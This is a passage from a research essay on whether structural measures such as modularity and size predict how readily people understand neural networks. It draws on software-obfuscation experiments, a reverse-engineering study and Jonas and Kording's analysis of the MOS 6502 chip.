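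Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, ran five experiments with students from four universities. The students tried to understand or attack two Java programs, working from source code that a tool had reconstructed from the compiled versions. The experiments covered two kinds of obfuscation:

- Identifier renaming replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones.
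- Opaque predicates add conditions that always give the same answer, although this is hard to see. For example, a program might check whether x(x + 1) is even, which is true for every whole number x, and include a branch of code that will never run.

Renaming did more than opaque predicates to stop students from completing the attacks, the opposite of what one would expect from complexity metrics. Adding five opaque predicates to the earlier item-counting function would raise its cyclomatic complexity from 6 to 11, while renaming everything in it would leave the score at 6. Ceccato and colleagues note that researchers had previously assessed obfuscation only indirectly, with such metrics or by considering how hard it makes automatic analysis.

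This single comparison used particular tasks and student readers, but it shows that removing names can hinder readers more than adding apparent complexity. It does not establish whether structural metrics predict reading time better or worse without names. Testing that would require many programs of varying complexity, all without names.

Removing names may also reduce the differences between readers. Two earlier experiments in *The effectiveness of source code obfuscation* (2009) found that obfuscation reduced the influence of an attacker's skill and experience on the chance of success. If unfamiliar networks have a similar effect, variation between people would interfere less with a structural measure than it does in ordinary code.

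*Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Viticchié, Regano and colleagues, 2017) tested another technique, VarMerge, which combines several variables into one. For example, a program could store the numbers 7 and 42 as 7,042, and a reader would have to discover that this is two numbers. Students who attacked two C programs took significantly longer when the variables were merged, and made about a sixth as many successful attacks per unit of time. The merged program has fewer variables, so a count of variables would make it look simpler. Merging variables loosely resembles superposition, but a fixed rule separates merged variables exactly, while overlapping features in a network can interfere with each other.

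These experiments measured success at a few set tasks. In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) devised a stricter test for people who reverse engineer compiled programs. The reader writes source code, which a computer compiles and compares with the original program. An exact match counts as perfect understanding. The researchers collected snapshots of more than 300 successful attempts, which let them follow a reader's progress without interviews or personal judgement.

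Such records are good for testing a measure because every successful reader has met the same standard. But someone could reproduce a program instruction by instruction without knowing its purpose. The test would also be useless for a network if a reader could pass by copying the weights. A closer equivalent for networks is to write one by hand that solves the task in the same way, as ARC did with some of its small models.

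An exact match would also let researchers compare human readers with AI agents without a language model as judge. The 2026 comparison of people and agents on compiled programs used a seven-point scale of understanding instead.

### A modular system that standard methods did not explain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies methods that do not rely on knowing a system's design to the MOS 6502, a chip that is modular by design and was used in early home computers. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring well enough to simulate it playing video games.

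Engineers understand this chip at every level. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form larger parts such as adders, and these belong to units that do arithmetic, store numbers or decode instructions. Jonas and Kording asked whether popular neuroscience methods would recover this hierarchy from complete data on the chip's 3,510 transistors.

In one form of ablation, the researchers forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 others were necessary for all three games and 186 were necessary for only one. If we count each failed game as one unit of effect, each of those 186 has a causal-locality share of 1, the maximum. Yet no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, one of the three games, because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition,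 that the games use in different ways.

Other methods found real structure but not an explanation:

- Grouping transistors by their wiring identified some that store the chip's state and others that act as inverters. It came nowhere near showing how the chip works.
- Testing whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator (both store numbers). In one game, it missed the influence in the other direction.
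- Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

Some transistors also seemed to respond to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Labelling them "brightness detectors" would be the same kind of mistake as naming a neuron after the inputs that activate it most strongly without checking how the network uses it.

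The chip's modules are therefore real, and students learn about them from diagrams, but a reader without the diagrams may not find them. Parnas's argument assumes that readers know where one module ends and the next begins. Someone studying a network has to find those boundaries, and a high modularity score does not guarantee that they will find them quickly.

Jonas and Kording concede several weaknesses in their methods. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, so ablations would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Their compression method could find only linear patterns, although transistors interact nonlinearly. They also used standard methods without trying to improve them for the chip.

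Another objection is that the rules of each game are in a separate program that the chip reads from memory. Examining the chip could not reveal those rules, whereas a network's weights contain whatever it has learned about its task. Interpretability researchers also choose prompts that isolate one behaviour, and test a hypothesis by replacing activations from one prompt with those from another. Jonas and Kording did not try this on the chip. Their result gives good reason to distrust broad ablations and correlations, but less reason to doubt more targeted experiments.

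They also say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. That would require choosing a human concept in advance. Searching for adders would have worked on the chip because people designed it, but it would have failed on the network that learned modular addition with a Fourier transform.

### How far the comparison with software goes

Structural measures could be less useful for networks than for software. Programmers usually expect other people to read their code, so they organize it to help those readers. A programmer who writes short functions may also choose clear names and keep documentation up to date, so a good structural score can reflect other kinds of care that save readers time. Ordinary training rewards a network's outputs and doesn't reward readability, and adding a penalty that makes the network modular or sparse brings none of these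 other benefits.

The effect of size is more likely to carry over, because a reader has more places to search in a larger system, whether people wrote it or training produced it. But the effect depends on how much of the system the reader needs to understand. The six developers modified 298 of the 379 Java files across the four programs, so the size of the whole program mattered to their work. Someone studying one behaviour of a large network may need to understand only a small circuit, although they have to find it first.

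Networks also respond to damage differently from this chip. About 44% of its transistors were necessary for every game, so removing one had an obvious effect. In a language model, other parts often compensate for a missing head or layer, which can hide what it did.

The four Norwegian programs cost about €156,000 to build, and the maintenance project cost another €50,000, but researchers got only four systems to rank. Researchers can train dozens of small networks to equal performance for much less, vary the networks' modularity and size separately, and spend most of the money on readers.
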